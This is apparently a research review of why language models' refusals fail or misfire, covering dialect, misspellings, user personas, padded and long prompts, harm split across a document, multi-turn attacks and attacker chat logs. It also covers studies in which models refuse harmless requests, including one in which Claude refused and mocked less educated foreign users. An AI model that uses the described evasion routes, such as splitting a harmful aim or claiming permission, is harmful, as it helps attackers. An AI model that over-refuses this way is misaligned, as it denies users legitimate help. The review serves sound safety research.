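The eight models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and comparable figures for newer models are hard to find. Researchers still use SORRY-Bench, but often for other purposes. For example, *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) ran it on Qwen 3.5 27B to test a style of refusal that offers support to people in distress.

There also seems to be no controlled test of how natural typing errors affect refusals. SORRY-Bench's misspellings are deliberate rewrites and may differ from the errors people make. Someone typing on a phone hits neighbouring keys and accepts wrong autocorrections, while someone learning English may spell words as they sound. These errors produce different tokens, so a result for one kind may not apply to another.

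A better test would take real user requests, both harmless and harmful, and compare each with a copy in which only the spelling has been corrected.

### Other tests of dialect

For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a set of 5,694 harmful prompts covering 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. They rewrote their basic prompts in an "uncommon dialect" and, separately, with a claim that an authority endorsed the request. If every basic prompt received both rewrites, about 1,900 are in dialect, more than four times as many as in SORRY-Bench.

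A GPT-4 model wrote the dialect versions from three examples, and people checked them and corrected those that had lost the original meaning. The published example begins with "Mate" and drops the final *g* from a verb. In the same style, the request about the shirt might become *Mate, can ya tell us how to get red wine outta me shirt?* Zeng and colleagues intended these rewrites to imitate both dialect speakers and people who learned English as a second language, but the two groups write quite differently, so a single "dialect" category can hide an effect that applies to only one of them. A model's imitation of a dialect may also be closer to a caricature than to the way its speakers write.

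Across the whole set, refusal rates for the 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These averages mix the dialect prompts with the others, so they don't show whether dialect made any difference. Zeng and colleagues published the prompts, replies and grades, so someone could calculate the difference. The Gemini results would need separate treatment, because the researchers counted a prompt as refused when Google's built-in safety filter blocked it. A difference there could come from how the filter handles dialect rather than from the model.

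Xu (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in May 2026 for *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*. Translating harmful requests into Shanghainese, Cantonese or classical Chinese, without changing them in any other way, drew harmful answers only 0–8% of the time, similar to the rate for plain English or Mandarin.

### Refusals of less educated and foreign users

Most people who misspell words or write in dialect aren't trying to get around a chatbot's refusals, so the greater risk for them may be that it refuses a harmless question because of how they write or who they seem to be. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested part of this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and the rest about common misconceptions. They put a short self-introduction, written as if by the user, before each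 question and told the model to pick an answer. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model picked none.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
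| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users about three times as often as it did when it had no description of the user. The other two models showed no such increase. Claude's refusals tended to involve topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, weapons and drugs. For example, it declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested discussing the user's interests instead. It answered the same question for other users.

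Some of the refusals had little to do with safety. In one, Claude declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of those Claude gave to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other two models. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have discouraged Claude from answering people it thought it might mislead.

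Claude's refusals rose only when a description combined a foreign background with little schooling. They didn't rise for more educated foreign users or for less educated Americans, even though the description of an astrophysicist from Mumbai was in non-native English and one of a Texan who fixes old cars was full of "ain't" and dropped *g*s. The results are therefore weak evidence that Claude reacted to poor English.

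A follow-up experiment also suggests that the user's stated background matters. The researchers wrote pairs of user descriptions that used very similar language and listed the same hobbies but differed in level of education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one. For an American, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. Refusals counted as incorrect, so these figures don't separate them from wrong answers.

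The study shows that one model from 2024 treated harmless questions differently because of what it was told about the user. It doesn't show what happens when a user makes mistakes in a question, because the questions never changed. The effect could extend to wording if a model infers someone's background from their spelling or dialect, but testing that would require changing the writing and leaving out the description. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions were stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the results, and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. But they point out that a chatbot with a memory feature may store similar details from earlier conversations.

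More recent research on dialect has looked at bias more broadly. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), which compares how people and language models respond to unusual spellings, cites *Large language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects*, a 2025 paper by Bui, Holtermann and colleagues. Discrimination can take forms other than refusal, such as unflattering assumptions about the writer, so the German paper's title doesn't show that dialect speakers get more refusals.

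### Why flagging non-standard language would be unfair

Even if dialect or misspelling weakens refusal in some models, unusual writing is a poor warning sign because it is usually innocent. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a research survey, notes that most misspellings are unintentional and that non-standard writing can also have cultural or social causes.

Harmful requests are also rare compared with harmless ones, so even a style that evaders favour would be a poor way to find them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 20% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones use non-standard language. Out of a million requests, flagging non-standard language would catch only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones, along with 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in 500 would be harmful. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any style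 that many ordinary users share.

The false alarms would also repeatedly affect the same people, including dialect speakers, people learning English and people with dyslexia. Some of them may depend on a chatbot because they find other sources hard to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly argue that the users who got the worst answers in their study were also the least able to check them.

An evader could avoid such a flag by running the request through a spellchecker, but someone who normally writes in a dialect would have to change how they write for every question.

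## Long and complex prompts

The remaining claim about wording is that length or complexity weakens refusal. But "long" can describe at least four kinds of prompt, and some are thousands of times longer than others:

- A wordy request uses more words than it needs. The long version of the question about the shirt took 68 words to ask what the short one asked in 14.
- A padded request is an ordinary request with unrelated text before or after it, such as a question at the end of a pasted report.
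- A scattered aim never appears as a request. The parts of a document add up to a harmful aim, and the model has to put them together.
- A long conversation builds up over many messages, all of which the model normally processes again before each reply.

### Why length might weaken refusal

One possible reason is mismatched generalisation. The harmful requests in collections such as AdvBench are mostly a sentence or two long. If a developer's refusal examples are similar, the model has learned to refuse harmful requests in short prompts and may not refuse one in the middle of a 100,000-token prompt. This explanation is weaker for wordy requests, because 68 words is not an unusual length for a chatbot message.

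Another possible reason is that a model divides its attention over more text. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score *s*, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*wᵢ* = e^*sᵢ* / Σ e^*sⱼ*.

If an attention head scores each of a request's 20 tokens 5 points higher than the tokens around it, the request gets about 75% of the attention weight with 1,000 tokens of padding, and about 3% with 100,000. These numbers are invented, and a real model has many heads, some of which may focus more sharply. But if attention spreads out like this, the model should get worse at carrying out the request as well as at refusing it.

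A harmful request can also be spread over many sentences, so that no single one states it. The model then has to work out the aim before judging it. In a long conversation, each message may look harmless by itself, and the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Qi and colleagues found that chat models rarely refuse once a harmful answer has begun, and something similar might happen when a model has already helped with the earlier steps of a task.

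There is little direct evidence about wordy requests. Xu's study of Chinese dialects found almost no correlation between a prompt's length and the number of queries an attack needed, but it included only successful attacks in that comparison, so the result doesn't show whether length made other attacks fail.

### Unrelated text around a request

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested padding on *agents*, models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in several steps. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with simulated tools, so the agents' actions had no real effects. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and the researchers also ran harmless tasks for comparison. They chose the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be more likely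 to come from length than difficulty.

They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, which at the upper end is longer than most novels. It came in four types:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- Wikipedia articles related to the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, which the prompt told the model to ignore

The padding went either before the task, resembling a record of earlier work, or after it, resembling extra material from the user. A judge model labelled refusals, and each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, based on a scoring guide, for how much of the task the agent completed.

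The table shows what happened as the researchers added random tokens after the task. A *context window* is the most text a model can accept at once.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
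| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond that |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in the results section the rate halves, which would make it about 40%. Either way, Grok's refusals fell while GPT-4.1-nano's rose, so padding had no consistent effect on refusal. The trend also reversed within GPT-4.1-nano, which refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000.

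Both models had lost much of their ability by about 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of their context windows. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training may focus on shorter texts, which would make very long tasks unfamiliar, harmful or not.

GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest share of harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. Padding after the task put up to 200,000 tokens between the instructions and the point where the model began work.

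The researchers tested how refusals varied with prompt length by adding random tokens after the task, which hardly anyone would send to a chatbot. A real agent's context is more likely to hold code, web pages and tool output. Comparisons between models are also rough. The researchers used a different judge and different judging instructions for GPT-5, because the usual judge missed refusals that came with a harmless alternative. They also accessed the models through outside services, so some refusals could have come from a provider's filter rather than the model.

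In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent used at least one tool before refusing. These delayed refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The table counts them as refusals, but an agent with real tools might already have sent a message or collected private data by then.

### When lost ability looks like safety

As with misspellings, an agent that can no longer follow a harmful request does less harm even if it refuses no more often.

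GPT-4.1-nano refused more and lost ability. Its refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, so the share of harmful tasks it was willing to do fell from about 95% to 60%, or 0.63 of the original level. Its score on harmless tasks halved. If its ability on harmful tasks also halved, its score on those should have fallen to 0.63 × 0.5, or about 32% of the original. Hadeliya and colleagues report a threefold drop, which is very close to this estimate. The calculation is rough, since refused tasks could earn partial credit and the model may have refused some harmless ones. But it suggests that lost ability lowered the harmful-task score at least as much as the extra refusals did.

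Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model might reply that it can't help because it can't tell what the user wants, and a judge could count that as a refusal.

Counting completed harmful tasks can be a misleading way to measure a model's safety. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused much less often than it did without padding, but it couldn't complete harmful or harmless tasks. By that count, it would look very safe at the length where its refusals had fallen furthest. A later model that lost its refusals in the same way but could still complete tasks at that length would be far more dangerous.

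The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 weakly suggest this. As length increased up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, while its ability stayed fairly steady. But there were only 44 tasks, so one or two of them could account for a slight change.

### Harm that a model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of inference in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and put each into a document in four ways. One version stated the request outright. The others split its aim into two, three or four pieces, none of which stated it in full, and reassembling it took progressively more reasoning. Every document ended with the same neutral question about its contents.

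They tested each version with no other text, and with the pieces spread through about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from old books. They gave the resulting 1,200 prompts to 15 models. To check the divided versions, they used another model, which classified 295 of the 300 as still implying the original request.

The table shows the percentage of replies that fully served the harmful aim. The figures for inferred harm are averages over the three divided versions, calculated from the published results.

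| Model | Stated, no padding | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no padding | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 48 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0 | 2 | 9 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0 | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 9 | 92 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 45 | 73 | 94 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0 | 5 | 44 | 58 |

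On average, models fail much more because they have to infer the harm than because the prompt is long. Splitting up the request raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 44% without any padding. Adding 64,000 tokens to a request that stated the harm outright raised the rate only to 5%, and more than half of that increase came from Gemini 3 Flash. Padding also widened the gap between stated and inferred harm from 44 to 53 percentage points, with nearly all of the growth happening by 16,000 tokens.

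However, individual models differed widely from the average. When the harm had to be inferred, GPT-oss-120b handled short prompts well and long ones badly, so length affected it more than the need for inference did. Three of the 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, gave fewer harmful answers to requests with inferred harm at 64,000 tokens than with no padding.

The comparison also tests more than whether a model can infer the aim. The stated version contains only the request, while the divided versions contain some of the information a harmful answer needs, so a model can comply partly by organising what is already in the document. Some models may be more willing to summarise harmful material than to produce it, which would widen the gap even if they recognised the aim equally well in both.

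The scoring probably makes the models look safer than they are. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it scored 5. A reply with clearly prohibited content that didn't fully carry out the request could score 4 and count as safe. A reply could also count as safe if the model had failed to work out the aim of the request.

To measure how often models failed to put the pieces together, the researchers made harmless versions of the divided requests. Across the lengths tested, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out the harmless aim 95–100% of the time. At 64,000 tokens, the same models gave fully harmful answers to anywhere from about half to nearly all of the harmful versions. So these models could still follow the document, unlike Grok 4 Fast in the padding experiment. The figures for harmless requests are all multiples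 of 5%, which suggests that the check used few examples.

Giving a model more time to reason made harmful answers less common. For GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, harmful answers to inferred requests fell from 88% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. The researchers also examined GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the model worked out the request but failed to identify it as harmful in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning and complied anyway. At the highest setting, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

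Klerings and colleagues gave a different explanation for grammar, in which a model still represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. When the aims were scattered, GPT-oss-20b seems to have missed the harm more often than it noticed and ignored it. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer, so this is weaker evidence than a steering experiment would give.

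Fu and colleagues then tested two existing safety training methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both reduced harmful answers to stated requests from 28% to zero, but neither solved the problem when the harm had to be inferred.

| Version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Harmful answers, inferred harm (%) | False refusals on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 18 | 41.2 |
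| With STAR-1 | 45 | 36.4 |

The false refusals were on XSTest's short, safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words. STAR-1 caused nearly as many false refusals as SafePATH but prevented less than half as many harmful answers to inferred requests. Some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing more of everything. The researchers didn't measure refusals on harmless long documents, so we don't know how often the model would refuse to summarize a crime novel, for example.

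### Short prompts can be the weak point

*Safety for Whom?*, by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), complicates the idea that longer training examples would fix refusal failures on long prompts if short training prompts cause those failures. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Their prompt generator tended to write short requests, so they aimed for about a third of the prompts to have up to 8 words, a third 8 to 15, and a third more than 15.

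A model trained on 32,405 of these prompts refused more harmful political requests in every length group than one trained on 36,883 paraphrases of uncontrolled length. The difference was greatest for prompts of two to eight words and smallest for those over 15 words.

The political paraphrases seem to have been mostly long. Exact figures aren't available, but in a similar collection the researchers built about religion, 78.5% of the paraphrases had more than 15 words, compared with about 35% of the length-controlled prompts. If the political data followed the same pattern, the second model had seen few short requests during refusal training, and it lagged furthest behind on short requests.

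A model might fail to refuse harmful requests that are much longer or shorter than the ones it was trained on. The cause would then be distribution shift rather than length itself. If developers add long examples at the expense of short ones, the model could become worse at refusing short harmful requests.

Matching lengths doesn't explain the whole result, though. The length-controlled model also refused more of the prompts over 15 words, even though the paraphrases probably included more examples of that length. Something else about the data must have helped. The paraphrases deliberately included borderline requests, which may teach a less definite boundary. The main test prompts also came from the same generator as the length-controlled model's training data, which could have given that model an advantage at every length.

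The evidence also covers only one topic and one model, and has no confidence intervals. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated some other training runs with a different random seed, refusal of political requests changed by up to 4 points, so small differences in the longest group could be due to chance. The comparison by length covered only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the first model was better at recognising manipulation or more inclined to refuse political requests in general. "Long" here means more than 15 words, so the result isn't evidence about documents of 64,000 tokens.

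### Long conversations

Most of the available evidence on long conversations comes from tests in which someone tries to defeat the model. Cisco found that attacks succeeded more often over several messages than with a single prompt. This was true of open-weight models, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), and of 15 commercial models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Success rates for the commercial models ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with one prompt and from 7.9% to 88.3% with several.

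These tests can't isolate the effect of length, because an attacker who sends several messages also gets several tries and can adapt each one to the last reply. To test length alone, researchers could put the same harmful request at the end of harmless conversations of different lengths. If refusals fell as the conversations got longer, repeated tries or a change of tactics couldn't be the reason.

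### How complex are prompts in real misuse?

People who misuse chatbots may not use the complicated prompts that can work in laboratory tests. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined this in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They collected 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot datasets and from events where people tried to break chatbots' safeguards, and analysed 103,981 of them. They measured properties of users' messages such as length, readability, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a small language model.

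They sorted the conversations with automatic toxicity scores. If the user's messages were toxic, the conversation counted as an attempted jailbreak, and if the chatbot's replies were toxic too, it counted as a successful one. Everything else was normal. They then compared the groups using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

where X and Y are values drawn at random from the two groups. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap.

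Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed differences too small to matter by the researchers' standard (a delta between −0.15 and 0.15). The largest difference was in word count, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If we ignore ties, a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The other two differences outside that range were in variety of vocabulary and in how far software could compress the text. Both are related to length in this data, so all three may reflect the same small difference.

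Comparing toxic messages that got a toxic reply with those that didn't is more useful for studying refusal. None of the differences in length or complexity between the two groups passed the threshold, so these features did little to distinguish them.

Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak is a serious weakness, because toxicity is a poor measure of harmful intent. A user who swears at a chatbot could count as attempting a jailbreak, while a polite request for help with fraud would count as normal. They judged conversations by their content because intent is hard to measure, so their study provides evidence mostly about offensive language and little about carefully worded requests for dangerous help. Simple attacks could also be common because they are easy to write, even if complex ones work better.

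Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence about people with criminal aims. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs and other files that attackers accidentally left exposed, including records from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers mostly used closed models, which are hard to study in the laboratory.

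Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and this often worked. Like persuasion, such a claim changes a request's content, so these successes are not evidence about wording. Some attackers also divided their work across several sessions. This resembles scattering an aim across a single prompt, except that each session may contain only part of the task, so even a model that is good at inferring harm might not have enough information to refuse.

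In one of the logs, a longer conversation made the model more resistant. An attacker said that a tool for flooding websites with traffic was for testing his own network, and the model helped him build it. The model objected more strongly as his later messages made the real purpose clearer, but by then he already had a working tool.

Cisco Talos describes selected cases and doesn't report how often each approach worked. The logs also come from people careless enough to expose them, so more skilled attackers may use methods that don't appear in them.

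## What models learn to associate with refusal besides harm

If the harmful examples in refusal training share a grammatical pattern or certain words, a model can learn to refuse based on those features as well as on harm. A *spurious cue* is a feature that appears alongside refusals in the training data but doesn't make a request harmful. A model that relies on one may answer a harmful request that lacks the cue and refuse a harmless request that has it.

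### How a model learns a spurious cue

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and 500 harmless ones, each paired with an answer. The developer's staff wrote the harmful requests, nearly always as commands. The harmless ones came from users, who mostly asked questions.

| Training examples | Commands | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (refused) | 475 | 25 |
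| Harmless (answered) | 100 | 400 |

A model could give the right reply to 875 of the 1,000 requests without detecting harm, by refusing every command and answering every question. It could get all 1,000 right by relying only on harm, but harm is often hard to recognise, while grammar is easy. Training strengthens any feature that makes the right reply more probable, and grammar does this for those 875 requests. The model can still get most of the 125 exceptions right by using their content or memorising them.

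Commands make up 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones, so seeing a command multiplies the odds that refusal is the right reply by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Seeing a question multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. Suppose the content of a harmful request gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of refusal. A harmless request with an alarming word in it, such as *Tell me how to kill the mould on a cotton shirt*, might have odds of 1 to 2. A model that treated content and grammar as independent evidence would refuse with these probabilities:

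| Request | Worded as a command | Worded as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 38% |
| Harmless but alarming | 70% | 3% |

The model would usually answer the harmful question and refuse the harmless command. In *Mood Matters*, Gemma-2 2B made both kinds of error. It gave more harmful answers to conditionals than to commands, and it refused more harmless commands than harmless conditionals. Training pushes a real model's scores in the same direction as this calculation, though the model doesn't carry it out.

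A test set with the same mix of commands and questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cue would make the model more accurate on that set.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how refusal spreads during training. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts that it processes in a similar way. Throughout training, the model processed harmless prompts that looked harmful very similarly to harmful ones. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

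### Harmless wording inside harmful requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, might include "can you help me" and "create a video". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to treat such harmless phrases as cues to refuse. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in a safety training set, so that a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They also made three progressively less similar versions of each cleaned-up request.

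The table shows how often a version of Llama-3 8B with its refusals removed declined these harmless requests before and after safety training. The training gave most of its weight to answering harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2 | 64.3 |
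| Only the general topic kept | 2.0 | 45.4 |

The model refused less often as requests became less similar to the training text, as expected if the wording they still share with it acts as a cue to refuse. But closely paraphrasing a request barely changed the refusal rate, so the model seems to associate refusal more with the things and actions mentioned than with the exact sentence.

Much of the increase probably comes from the model becoming more likely to refuse in general, rather than from particular cues. In another test, Xue and colleagues trained the same model on refusals and a standard set of ordinary instructions, and it then refused 96% of school maths problems, even though these have little wording in common with harmful requests.

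### Syntactic templates

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied whether models link a sentence's grammar to its subject area. They define a *syntactic template* as a sequence of parts of speech that appears often in the training data. *Where is Paris located?* and *Whereabouts is Paris situated?* have the same template. A model still answered "France" to *Quickly sit Paris clouded?*, a nonsense question with that template.

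A template is a spurious sign of a subject area if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template).

If 30% of geography questions but only 2% of all questions shared one template, a model could often guess that a question with that template was about geography without considering its words.

To see whether models learn such links, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. Each example stated a fact, such as which country a place is in. There were 17 kinds of fact, each with its own template. The researchers then changed the words, the grammar or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

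| Version of the sentence | Usual template for that fact | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 92 | 51 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 43 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 22 | 27 |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 75 | 63 |

Replacing words with their antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence but hardly affected accuracy, while using another subject's template cut accuracy by about 40 points. A larger model didn't prevent the drop. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 94% to 40% when the original words were put in another subject's template. But grammar wasn't enough by itself, because the 7-billion-parameter model was right only 22% of the time when the usual template was filled with random words. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical of this experiment.

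The experiment also used deliberately vague sentences that indicated little more than an association between two things, so the template was often the best clue to which fact the model should supply. When Catalonia appeared in another subject's template, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain", which is a sensible answer to a different question. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on a template, but not how often they do so when the words make the question clear.

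Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained. In a task labelling short posts as positive, negative or neutral, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with templates classed as familiar and 36% with the others. OLMo-2 7B scored 85% and 48%.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. For each post, the researchers classed a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym, so a gap would probably appear even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject. Another problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data.

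They then added text based on training templates to 1,000 harmful requests. Without the added text, OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of the requests. Templates from a part of the training data that contains no refusals lowered the refusal rate in nine of ten variations, in one case to 2.5%. Templates from maths problems lowered it in two variations but raised it in eight, in one case to 78.5%. The paper's summary marks two of the increases, of 8 and 25 points, as decreases.

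Grammar alone can't explain the largest drop in refusals. Synonyms in the same template and position lowered refusals only to 36%, so the particular words must have mattered more than the sequence of parts of speech. The added text also gave the model something else to respond to, which is a larger change than rewording. The researchers counted refusals in this test, not harmful answers, so some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been useless.

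### Fixed phrases in refusals

The replies in the training data can also affect which cues a model learns. Developers' example refusals often open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what happens when the phrase or the reason is missing.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests were the same each time, but the refusals contained the stock phrase, the explanation or both. They then tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model failed to answer properly, calculated from the published compliance rates.

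| Model | Stock phrase only | Phrase and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 60 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 48 | 24 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 46 | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 53 | 29 |

Training models on explanations alone, without the stock phrase, cut false refusals by 20 to 25 points compared with training on both parts. These models were only slightly less safe, complying with 0–6% of the requests in two harmful sets, compared with 0–3% for models trained on both parts.

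The explanations were longer than the stock phrases, so length might have caused the difference. To check, Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a stock phrase. Models trained on the shortened explanations still made far fewer false refusals than those trained on the stock phrases alone. The same ranking appeared with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

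A likely reason is that, with a fixed opening, the model only has to learn when to produce one phrase, and an alarming word in the prompt may be enough to predict that. To write an explanation, it has to use more of the request, because the reason for refusing to help with counterfeiting differs from the reason for refusing to help with a burglary. Consistent with this, explanations naming the specific activity led to fewer false refusals than vague ones about "this kind of behavior".

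The researchers looked for direct evidence by blanking out one token of a prompt at a time and measuring how much this changed Llama-3.1 8B's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. They then sorted the influential words by hand for 79 harmless XSTest prompts. For the model trained on both parts, these words only sounded risky in 48 prompts and were meaningless in another 24. For the model trained on explanations alone, they were relevant to the meaning in 78 of the 79. The sorting took some judgement, since "kill" in a question about killing mould is both alarming and essential to the meaning.

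An opening phrase can increase false refusals even if it doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama-3.1 8B's false refusals rose from 35% to 55%, nearly as high as the 60% with the usual refusal phrase. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one lowered the rate to 45%. Repetition therefore accounts for much of the increase, although varied phrases still led to more false refusals than no phrase.

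Their most direct test of word cues used the words *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. For each word, they trained a model on data in which only the refusals of harmful requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, opened with the stock phrase. The other refusals contained only an explanation. They tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. The table shows the percentage refused.

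| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock phrases in training | Phrase attached to this word | Phrase attached to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 20 | 30 | 17 |
| kill | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| money | 40 | 64 | 58 |
| steal | 36 | 48 | 35 |
| shoot | 12 | 28 | 12 |

The last column, calculated from the published results, is the fairest comparison because those models were trained on the same requests and a similar number of stock phrases. False refusals were higher for all five words when the phrase accompanied that word in training, but for "kill" and "money" the difference is only about three prompts out of 50. False refusals for "money" rose sharply almost regardless of which word the phrase accompanied, so the large increase isn't evidence of a cue specific to "money".

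This experiment is better evidence for spurious cues than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers created the link between word and phrase. But it covers only single words and false refusals. An equivalent test for grammar would attach the stock phrase only to refusals of commands, then measure refusals of both harmless commands and harmful questions.

### How much rephrasing changes false refusals

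Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared the effect of rephrasing with other causes of false refusals. They gave 16 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Each prompt asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, would label a text. The researchers used 15 *personas* and nine wordings of each prompt. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they tested each text with ten randomly chosen combinations of persona and wording.

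The models refused 1.4% of the prompts about sentence logic, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness. Differences between models were much larger. On offensiveness, Llama-2 13B refused 87% of prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Overall, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and finally the wording.

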